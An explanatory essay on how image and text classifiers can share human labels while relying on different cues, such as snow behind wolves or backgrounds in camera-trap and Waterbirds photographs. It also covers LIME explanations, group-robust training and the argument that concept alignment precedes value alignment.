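# Shared labels and different concepts in machine classification

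## What it means to share a label and to share a concept

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it a label from a list that people have chosen, like "cow", "wolf" or "pedestrian". Classifiers sort the pictures on a phone, screen X-rays and pick out the people in front of a self-driving car. Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values that engineers tune automatically on examples. Researchers in computer vision and cognitive science have collected cases in which a classifier seems not to apply these ordinary words even roughly as a person would. In the best known of them, the program gave the right word often enough to look competent, but it did so by relying on the scenery in the picture.

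### How a classifier learns, and how engineers score it

To build a classifier, engineers collect examples and have people attach the right name to each. They then split the collection at random into a training set and a test set, which they hold out until the end. In training, the program guesses a name for a photograph, the software measures how far the guess is from the human answer, and an optimisation procedure shifts the adjustable values a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many rounds the procedure arrives at a function f for which the average error on the training set,

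(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

is small. Here n is the number of training photographs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is the name a person gave it, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The technical term is empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in the sum refers to the reason why yᵢ is the right name. A *cue* is any feature of the input that a classifier uses to choose its answer, and every cue that predicts the name brings the sum down, whether it belongs to the animal or to the field behind it.

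The engineers then run the finished program on the test set and measure its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. This catches a program that has merely memorised its training photographs, but little else, because a random split gives the test photographs the same patterns as the training photographs. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. The shuffling makes the test a fair measure of how well a program handles digits like those it trained on, but it discards the information about what changes from one writer to the next. Nobody shuffles the data that a program receives outside the laboratory.

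*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy case in which a simple three-layer network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test: going by shape, going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. These rules would have agreed on any number of further test pictures from the same source, so testing on them could not have shown which rule the network used. The network's design determined which rule it learned. A convolutional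 network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

When a machine or an animal performs a task as we do, people tacitly assume that it uses a strategy like ours, and they are slow to suspect otherwise. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, which one of them heard in conversation with another scientist, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour. Rats see colour poorly, and these were smelling the paint.

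### Cows and camels

The standard illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Suppose we have 500 photographs of cows, 95% of which show the cow on grass, and 500 of camels, 95% of which show the camel on sand. That leaves 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. One program, the grass detector, answers "cow" whenever it finds grass and "camel" whenever it finds sand. Another, the shape classifier, uses the animal's outline and gets 5% of photographs wrong on either background.

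| Photographs | Grass detector, right answers | Shape classifier, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 in the original collection | 950 | 950 |
| The 950 with the usual background | 950 | about 903 |
| The 50 with the mismatched background | 0 | about 47 |
| A new set of 1,000, backgrounds evenly mixed | 500 | 950 |

Both programs score 95% on the original collection. An engineer with only that figure has no reason to prefer one to the other, and testing them on ten times as many photographs from the same source would not help. On the evenly mixed set, the grass detector does no better than chance, while the shape classifier still scores 95%.

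Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly presented the cow and the camel as a thought experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) mistakenly retells it as an experiment by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, in which a network trained on cows and camels failed on cows at the beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery and colleagues ran three photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial labelling service. It labelled the cow on a pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among the top five labels for either photograph of cows by the sea. These three photographs only illustrate the problem. The real evidence on backgrounds comes from the measurements they made of classifiers they had trained to recognize wild animals photographed by automatic cameras.

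### The terms

A *label* is the word or class name that a classifier outputs. A *concept* is what determines how a person or machine applies a label across cases, including unfamiliar ones, and what they infer from it. A person who has the concept of a cow will apply the word to a cow on a beach or in a lorry, and will expect the animal to eat, to move off if someone shouts at it, and perhaps to have a calf. A program that only sorts photographs draws no inferences, so its concept is just the pattern in how it applies the label. Inference matters a good deal in a self-driving car, which uses the label to predict where the thing will go next.

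*Label agreement* is the share of a given set of cases on which two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, give the same label. It depends on which cases are in the set. In the example, the grass detector and the shape classifier give the same label to 90.5% of the original photographs but 50% of the evenly mixed ones, though neither program changed. *Concept agreement* is agreement that also holds on unusual and altered cases and in the inferences drawn from the label.

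Grass, in the example, is a *spurious feature*, a cue that goes with a label in the training data but is not part of what people mean by the label. It is also a *background cue* because it lies outside the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The two definitions mostly pick out the same things. But if every cow on earth wore an ear tag, the tag would be a stable cue without being part of what "cow" means, so it would be spurious only under the first definition.

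The definition from Arjovsky and colleagues suggests a remedy. Suppose that 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, and 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and grass varies with the source, while the link between cows and their shape does not. Pooling and shuffling the photographs hides this difference, so Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources apart and look for features on which the same classifier is the best available in every source. This works only if the strength of the spurious link differs between the training sets. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the method to text classifiers, calls this the crucial assumption. If cows stood on grass in exactly 95% of the photographs from every country, the method could not identify the link to grass as spurious.

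A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The evenly mixed set is an example. A shift need not be harmful, and this one does not affect the shape classifier, but a shift can reveal differences between programs that scored alike on the original test. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes training several models that score about equally on familiar data but behave differently on other data. The number of such models indicates how far the data are from determining a single solution. The paper also warns that a model can do well on shifted data by accident, so passing one altered test is not enough. For example, a program that detected only humps would pass the evenly mixed test but fail on a portrait of a camel's head.

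### The thesis of *Concept Alignment*

Much discussion of AI safety is about *value alignment*, the aim of building systems that share human values or act in accordance with them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems and people need to share concepts first. People can debate their values in courts and parliaments because they already conceive of the world in much the same way. Without shared concepts, a shared vocabulary is little help. An Aristotelian physicist and a Newtonian both speak of "motion", but they could not argue about it productively, because the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian the paths of projectiles. Similarly, a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one will believe that the tall glass holds more, so a child and an adult who both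 want fair shares will still disagree about who got more.

The thesis has two parts, then. Shared words do not guarantee shared concepts, and people and machines must align their concepts before they can align their values. To show that machines are already in the position of the child with the juice, Rane and colleagues give three examples:

- Facebook software put a "primates" label on a video of Black men.
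- An Uber test car killed a pedestrian because, as they put it, it "didn't understand the concept of crossing the street without using a crosswalk".
- A classifier learned the label "wolf" to mean the snow in the background.

Each example gets a single clause, which leaves out what the system's training data contained, what investigators found, and whether a more ordinary explanation would do. The first two examples come from news reports by The New York Times and National Public Radio, and the wolf example comes from a research paper. The later sections check each example against its primary source. There is also a more basic dispute about whether a program that relies on the wrong cue has a different concept or only a poor detector for the same one.

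Rane and colleagues propose using what a reasonable person could expect another person to understand as the standard, rather than perfect agreement. When two people hear "apple", one may think of a sweet red one and the other of a tart green one, but they can still do the shopping together. Psychologists would have to find out by experiment what people can reasonably expect of each other, and people and machines would keep adjusting the standard in conversation. Later work puts more emphasis on conversation. *Alignment Games* (2026) describes collaborators whose shared language hides their different readings of a concept, and aims only for as much mutual understanding as the task requires.

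### Quine's gavagai

To explain why fluent use of a word doesn't prove that a speaker shares our concept, Rane and colleagues rely on an argument that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine published in 1960. In it, a linguist lives among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To test it, she points to a rabbit of a different colour and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker assents. She points to an owl and he dissents. After enough of these tests, she knows what prompts assent and dissent, and the pattern matches her own use of "rabbit" exactly.

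"Gavagai" might equally refer to an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present wherever there is a rabbit. The speaker would have assented and dissented on the same occasions whichever was meant. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but she would first have to translate "same", and she could do so in a way that fits any of the candidates. In practice she will choose "rabbit". According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine holds that she has no objective basis for that choice.

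The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine was claiming more than that meanings are hard to find out. He held that there is no fact of the matter for a translation to get right or wrong beyond what speakers are disposed to say and do. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Rane and colleagues draw from his argument, that a "shared conceptual structure", rather than the performance of language, should decide whether two parties understand each other. If Quine is right, no such structure lies behind the behaviour of either people or ChatGPT, so there is nothing to align.

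The thesis needs only the more modest observation that a limited record of how someone uses a word fits many different rules for using it, and a test set is such a record. The cow and camel example shows this without any philosophy of language. It also differs from the rabbit example in a way that helps engineers. Undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, and vice versa, so observing when speakers assent to "gavagai" can never show which of the two they mean. Cows and grass often appear separately, so anyone who suspects that a classifier is detecting grass can test it on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

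### From concepts to values

For the second part of the thesis, that concepts come before values, there is a formal argument in an earlier paper. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, consider a program that watches a person act and works out what the person wants, a technique that goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. From an observed path ζ the program estimates the rewards R that the person is pursuing:

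P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R).

To work out how likely the path is under given rewards, the standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct picture T of which actions lead where. But people simplify, and overlook things. The alternative is to estimate the rewards together with the picture T̃ that the person is actually using:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

In their example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to the bakery than to the fast food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she does not know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food place. An observer who assumes she knows which doors are unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast food place.

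In simulated mazes built on this pattern, one walker preferred a pink goal but did not know about the shortcuts, so it reached that goal in only one of three mazes and went to a yellow goal in the others. The standard method confidently inferred that the walker valued yellow more. The joint method, which also estimated the walker's beliefs about the maze, correctly inferred that it preferred pink. The two methods did about equally well when the walker knew about the shortcuts. When 100 human participants watched the same paths and answered the same questions, their answers were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

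This is decent evidence that an observer who ignores how a person sees a situation will misread what the person wants. It supports the thesis about labels less directly, because Alice's problem is that she doesn't know a fact about a door. She and the observer could agree on every case of "building", "door" and "bakery", and the mistake would still happen. The successful method infers the person's picture of the situation and their preference together, from the same few paths, using each to narrow down the other. It doesn't infer concepts first, so "prerequisite" is a stronger word than the mathematics supports.

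## The husky and wolf classifier that relied on snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a real classifier much like the imaginary grass detector in the cow and camel example. It told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and it is the wolf example that Rane and colleagues cite. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made the classifier faulty on purpose, to test whether their new method for explaining a classifier's answers would help people notice the fault.

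### Building a bad classifier

They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed each photograph through Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and took the output of its first pooling layer. A layer this early in the network detects only simple local patterns, such as edges and patches of colour. They then fitted a logistic regression to these features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

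On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues report this in a single sentence without counts, so a reader can't tell whether there were exceptions. Since a light background was enough, the classifier's "wolf" category was closer to "pictures that are pale at the bottom" than to "pictures with snow".

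In the 20 training photographs, the animals' looks and the snow both separated the two groups perfectly, so training could have produced a classifier that used either. But the early-layer features made a pale area easy to use and the shape of a muzzle hard to use. The complete network did not have this limitation. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) gave a later version of Inception a photograph of a husky with snow in the background, and the network classified it as "Eskimo dog", another name for a husky, with a probability of 83%. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that the snow rule came from the small classifier rather than from Google's network.

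Even when all the wolves in the training photographs are in snow and none of the huskies are, a classifier may not learn to rely on snow alone. Van Busschbach's bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023), repeated the set-up with 20 new training photographs and raw pixels instead of Inception's features. On ten test photographs with the same link between wolves and snow, the classifier got seven right. It mistook two huskies without snow for wolves and a wolf in snow for a husky.

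### How LIME works

The name of the method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It treats the classifier as a sealed box, changes the input and records what happens to the output. For a photograph that the classifier has labelled "wolf", it works like this:

1. The program divides the photograph into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the photograph and greys out a random selection of patches in each. Van Busschbach used 5,000 copies of a photograph with 72 patches.
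3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from which patches are visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
5. It displays the patches with the largest positive weights and hides the rest.

In symbols, x is the original photograph, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden one. The classifier's output is f(z), and g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the visible patches. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

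Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. Only a fixed number of patches may have a nonzero weight, which keeps the explanation short.

In a hypothetical example, a photograph has three patches: snow, head and body. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden. The three patches can be shown or hidden in eight combinations, and a linear model with a constant of 0.1 and a weight of 0.8 for the snow fits all eight exactly. The head and body get zero weight, so LIME displays only the snow.

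The method also works on text, with words in place of patches. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post introducing the method, gives the example of a classifier that labels the sentence "I hate this movie". The program runs the classifier on "I hate movie", "I this movie" and so on, and the results show that only "hate" affects the label. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that could use at most ten words from each review, so they knew which words the classifiers used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

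"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges limits to its method, LIME. The formula describes the classifier's behaviour only near one input. It also can't express a cue that belongs to the whole picture. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible.

Sokol and Flach go further and doubt that LIME's explanation showed the snow to be important at all, because of how the program hides patches. The version they examined fills each hidden patch with its own average colour, and snow filled this way still looks like snow. The choice of fill colour can affect the result. When they hid everything except one patch of their husky photograph, Inception still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% with average colours, but only 9% with black.

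This is a fair warning about LIME, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the wolf classifier relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying the patches out. If the program had instead left the snow looking like snow, LIME would have understated its importance, since hiding it would hardly have changed the output. The classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs is also evidence for the snow rule, and that evidence doesn't depend on LIME.

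### What the students noticed

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. In the other two, the classifier labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students answered three questions: whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers, and a majority decided whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

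| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All ten answers fitted the snow rule, and the two mistakes were the clearest evidence for it. But 15 students with training in the subject didn't mention snow at first, and the 12 who did also speculated about other patterns. Most of the students didn't trust the classifier even before they saw an explanation, so it didn't fool them as a group.

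It is less clear how much of the change LIME caused. The same people answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, or with useless ones. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) included these comparisons, using a similarly biased set of wolf and husky photographs and assigning 242 people recruited online to a separate group for each condition. They asked participants to predict the classifier's answers to new photographs, rather than whether they trusted it. Half the classifier's answers in the examples were wrong, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help.

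After 15 examples, participants without explanations correctly predicted 62.9% of the classifier's answers (guessing would give 50%). Those shown a heat map unrelated to the classifier scored 61.4%. Among the six real methods, participants scored highest, at 84.1%, with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activity to highlight parts of the image. Three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation. LIME was not among them, or among the other three, but the results make it unlikely that the students improved just because they had something extra to look at.

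The same researchers also tried photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which an ordinary network often confused, but none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows people where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. If the highlighted region is an ear, its shape, colour or fur could be responsible. Snow is a much easier case because it is in a different place from the animal. The researchers in both studies knew about the snow beforehand, so neither study tested whether explanations can reveal a cue nobody suspected.

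### How the experiment became an accident

Many retellings leave out that the researchers planted the fault. In Glasgow Science Centre's *Climate Innovations*, researchers write a program to tell huskies from wolves, see it get a husky wrong, and investigate, finding that snow was the cause. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020), a research paper on identifying electronic devices, describes a classifier that did very well in training but poorly in practice, for reasons that LIME then revealed. Some retellings also change the details. In PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), from a United States government laboratory, there is no snow, and the huskies were mostly indoors and the wolves outdoors. In FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Explainable AI* (2025), a teaching sheet, the huskies are the ones in the snow.

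An early version of the story appears in *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a write-up by the University of California, Irvine (UCI) of a talk given that year by Singh, the second of the paper's three authors. By UCI's account, one of his students made the classifier in a few hours and it "seemed to work—at first". The account doesn't mention that the fault was deliberate, though the paper states, "We trained this bad classifier intentionally".

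*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out the same error in another 2017 retelling. Its main subject is an older story, probably untrue, about an army network that was meant to spot tanks but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. It also jokes that in 25 years students will hear about ecologists who trained a network to count wolves. Glasgow Science Centre already tells the husky and wolf story on a page about monitoring endangered animals.

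The researchers arranged for snow to predict the label perfectly in a set of 20 photographs, far too few for any serious product. If a wolf detector trained with ordinary care had turned out to be a snow detector, we would have reason to worry about other classifiers trained that way. The experiment shows that a classifier can answer "wolf" because of snow, and that trained observers can miss it. It doesn't show how common this is. That requires evidence from ordinary data, such as the analysis in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) of a network that told huskies from malamutes mostly by the dog's head, but partly by grass and the heads of people nearby. Rane and colleagues are right about what the wolf classifier learned, but they present it as a discovery about machines when the researchers had set it up.

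### A text classifier with a fault that nobody planted

The same paper contains a better example of an accident. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection that researchers had used for years to compare methods. The classifier, a support vector machine, learned a boundary between the two classes from the words in each post. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection.

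LIME's explanations highlighted words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. With the headers removed, the classifier instead relied on the names of people who posted often.

The blog post includes a simple check on this sort of explanation, using a different classifier with the same problem. That classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of "Atheism", and LIME assigned weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message's header. If these weights were right, deleting both words would lower the probability to about 0.31. It did, so the two words had determined which religious label the message received.

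Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to estimate how the original classifier would do elsewhere. They also trained a second version on posts with many of the misleading words removed.

| Classifier | Test posts from the same collection | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier did only slightly better than chance. Anyone choosing between the two by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. But the headers and names don't account for the whole fall from 94.0% to 57.3%. The cleaned version also lost almost 20 points, either because some misleading words remained or because people write about religion differently on web pages than in newsgroup posts, a distribution shift that can also hurt a classifier that relies on sensible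 cues.

According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other text, and participants in an earlier study had looked at many of the mistakes without noticing this fault. Explanations allowed people who knew nothing about machine learning to reduce it. Online workers read ten explained posts at a time and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in all, and the workers removed about 200 words on average. The classifier then did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen.

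## Animals recognised by their backgrounds

Researchers deliberately made the wolf classifier rely on snow. Testing whether classifiers learn to rely on backgrounds without such intervention requires photographs that nobody selected to produce that effect, such as those from camera traps. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. No photographer frames the pictures, and because each camera stays in one place, its pictures all have nearly the same background.

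### Camera traps at new sites

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 photographs from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Biologists had sorted the photographs into 15 classes, such as "coyote" and "bird". The researchers trained a classifier on photographs from ten of the cameras, then tested it on photographs that the same cameras took on other days and on photographs from nine other cameras at new sites. All the cameras were in one region, so the animals and plants were much the same. The classifier was Inception-v3, another version of the Google network used in the wolf experiment. It had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

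| Wrong answers | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, with a burst of frames counted as right if any frame is | 5.52% | 12.06% |

The error rate more than doubled in every row. Nobody planted a cue in these photographs, and testing only at the training sites would not have revealed the problem. Training on more photographs from the same sites hardly helped. The classifier got 80.6% of the cropped pictures from new sites right when trained on a quarter of the photographs, and 83.4% when trained on all of them.

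It is harder to say how much of this the background caused. Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it halved the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error at new sites was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. Cropped images still show some scenery in the corners, and new sites also differ in lighting, camera angle and sometimes camera type. Some of the mistakes look ordinary, such as labelling a bobcat "cat" in all three frames of one burst, with an average confidence of 0.82.

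Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which only had to draw a box around each animal. These scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones, and the gap nearly vanished when they could use whole bursts of photographs. The ability to find animals carried over to new places much better than the ability to name them. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) builds on this by running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a small number of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still use the original photographs as a test, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which pairs them with pictures from the African savanna.

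### Removing the object and swapping the scenery

The camera-trap photographs differed in more than one respect, but Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and edited them in several ways. In one version, they covered the object by repeating a strip of scenery across the picture. In two others, they pasted the object onto scenery from another photograph, which came from the same class in one version and from a random class in the other.

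Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scenery, which can lower accuracy whatever the new background is. Both pasted versions have this damage, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of the background's association with a particular kind of animal.

The researchers first trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks got around 40–50% of the answers right, even on the unedited photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which partly indicates the size of the object. Even so, the scenery in ordinary photographs clearly predicts the label.

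Networks trained on complete photographs did use it. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard network design, trained in two ways.

| Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on scenery from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on scenery from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
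| Difference between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks perform almost identically on the original photographs, but the one trained on nine classes depends on the background more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues suspected that it had too few photographs or too few fine distinctions to learn from. Varying each of these barely changed the gap, which they left unexplained.

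Both networks recognised objects mainly by the objects themselves, though the background changed some of their decisions. When the scenery came from a random class, both scored about 76%, whereas a program that used only the scenery, like the grass detector, would have scored about 11%.

The paper's most alarming figure comes from a search for the worst case. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background in the collection made the network misclassify the object as the background's class. A single picture of insect scenery could make the network label up to 52% of the other objects "insect". These results show what could happen with an adversary or very bad luck, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a classifier will go wrong on ordinary photographs.

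Networks that did better on ImageNet extracted more information from backgrounds, but misleading backgrounds reduced their accuracy less. Training on objects with random backgrounds removed most of the dependence on backgrounds and raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background had helped.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

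Pasting every object onto random scenery is laborious, and it works only if someone can cut the objects out. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried changing the training objective instead. They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new scenery so that most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. The classifier has to tell the two kinds of bird apart.

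The link between bird and background is therefore as artificial as the snow behind the wolves, so Waterbirds can't show how often models come to rely on backgrounds when nobody has arranged such a link. Its advantage is that researchers know whether each photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and whether the background is water or land. They can measure accuracy separately for each of the four combinations and report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest of the four.

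After ordinary training, ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on test photographs but only 60.0% in its worst group. Waterbirds on land, the rarest combination, appear in just 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, so a network that got every such bird wrong would lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy on data with the same mix. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which uses the same dataset, notes that the 5,794 test photographs have a different balance of groups.

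Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples. The method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the function f that minimises

max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. The program works out the average loss in each group separately, and only the largest of these counts.

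In the cow and camel example, the grass detector and the shape classifier have the same average error, but the grass detector misclassifies every cow on sand. Its largest group error is therefore 100%, compared with 5% for the shape classifier, so the new objective strongly favours the shape classifier.

The program gives each group a weight. It tests the network on some examples from a group, raises the group's weight if the loss is high, and then adjusts the network by an amount that depends on the weight. Groups that the network handles badly therefore gain more influence on training.

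This alone isn't enough, because a large network can memorise its training photographs. Once it classifies all 4,795 correctly, the loss is close to zero in every group, which leaves little for either objective to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large adjustable values, which stops the network from fitting the training photographs perfectly.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
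|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Largest group loss, standard penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Largest group loss, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Largest group loss, strong penalty, extra allowance for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The second row shows that the penalty made ordinary training much worse for the rare group of birds, because a network that cannot fit everything and has to minimise the average loss will fit the common groups at the expense of the rare one. The allowance in the last row adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the researchers tune. The allowance is larger for small groups because a network is more likely to memorise a small group than to learn something general from it.

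A simpler method did nearly as well on the birds. When the researchers drew training examples equally often from all four groups, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for their own method in the same comparison. But on the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while their method did clearly better.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

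Computing a loss for each group requires a record of which group each training photograph belongs to. This record isn't needed once the classifier is in use. To make it, someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on a particular cue, such as the background, and then record that cue for thousands of pictures. For Waterbirds, the record already existed because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves. Nobody had made one for the camera traps' lighting and angles.

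Some later methods look for the groups automatically, starting from the classifier's mistakes. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Domino, which finds sets of images on which a classifier does poorly and looks for words that describe them. Domino needs the correct labels for the images but doesn't need a list of suspected groups in advance.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts instead from likely cues, which a language model lists as things that often accompany the object. A detector that can search for anything named in words scores each picture for those things, and a cut-off divides the pictures into four groups, with or without the object and with or without the cue. Further training makes the vision-language model more likely to report the object when it appears without the cue,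 and less likely to report it when only the cue appears.

The paper reports Waterbirds results for CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text and can score an image against any written label. Without further training, CLIP averaged 90.8% but got only 44.9% in its worst group. The method of Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst group to 73.7%, and the new method raised it to 79.6% while keeping the average at 90.9%. This is impressive for groups built from cues, but the procedure can only remove a cue that the language model proposes and the detector can find. Both would probably miss a faint mark in the corner of a picture.

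### What a drop in accuracy means for image-text models

CLIP learned from captions, which describe far more than the fixed lists of classes used to train the earlier classifiers. Its score on Waterbirds suggests that this did not make it depend less on scenery, but those images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. CounterAnimal, a benchmark from 2024, uses photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into an easy set and a hard set that is meant to have less typical backgrounds.

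Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, criticise the benchmark for treating a drop in accuracy as proof of background reliance. They say it used CLIP's own accuracy to sort photographs into easy and hard sets, and that the sets differ in more than background. The flamingos, for instance, stand in different poses. They wanted to know why the version of CLIP they examined got 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set wrong.

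CLIP divides a picture into small square patches. Their method groups similar patches, blocks the network from using one group at a time, and measures how far the match between picture and label falls. A large fall means those patches mattered. If the patches behind a wrong answer lie mostly outside the animal, the method counts the mistake as background-driven. If they lie on the animal, the method uses another AI model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the wrong class looks like the right one, as a siamang looks like a chimpanzee.

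Background-driven mistakes made up 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set. Across the benchmark, about 60% of errors were confusions between similar classes. The background doesn't cause the error when CLIP labels a jaguar "cheetah" while relying on the jaguar's own body. As a share of all the photographs, background-driven mistakes rose from about 2.0% on the easy set to about 3.4% on the hard set. This increase accounts for only about a tenth of the drop in accuracy.

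Agarwal and colleagues built their own benchmark, COVAR, to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. That gave 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 altered versions of each picture, changing properties such as size, angle and position, which brought the total to 396,000.

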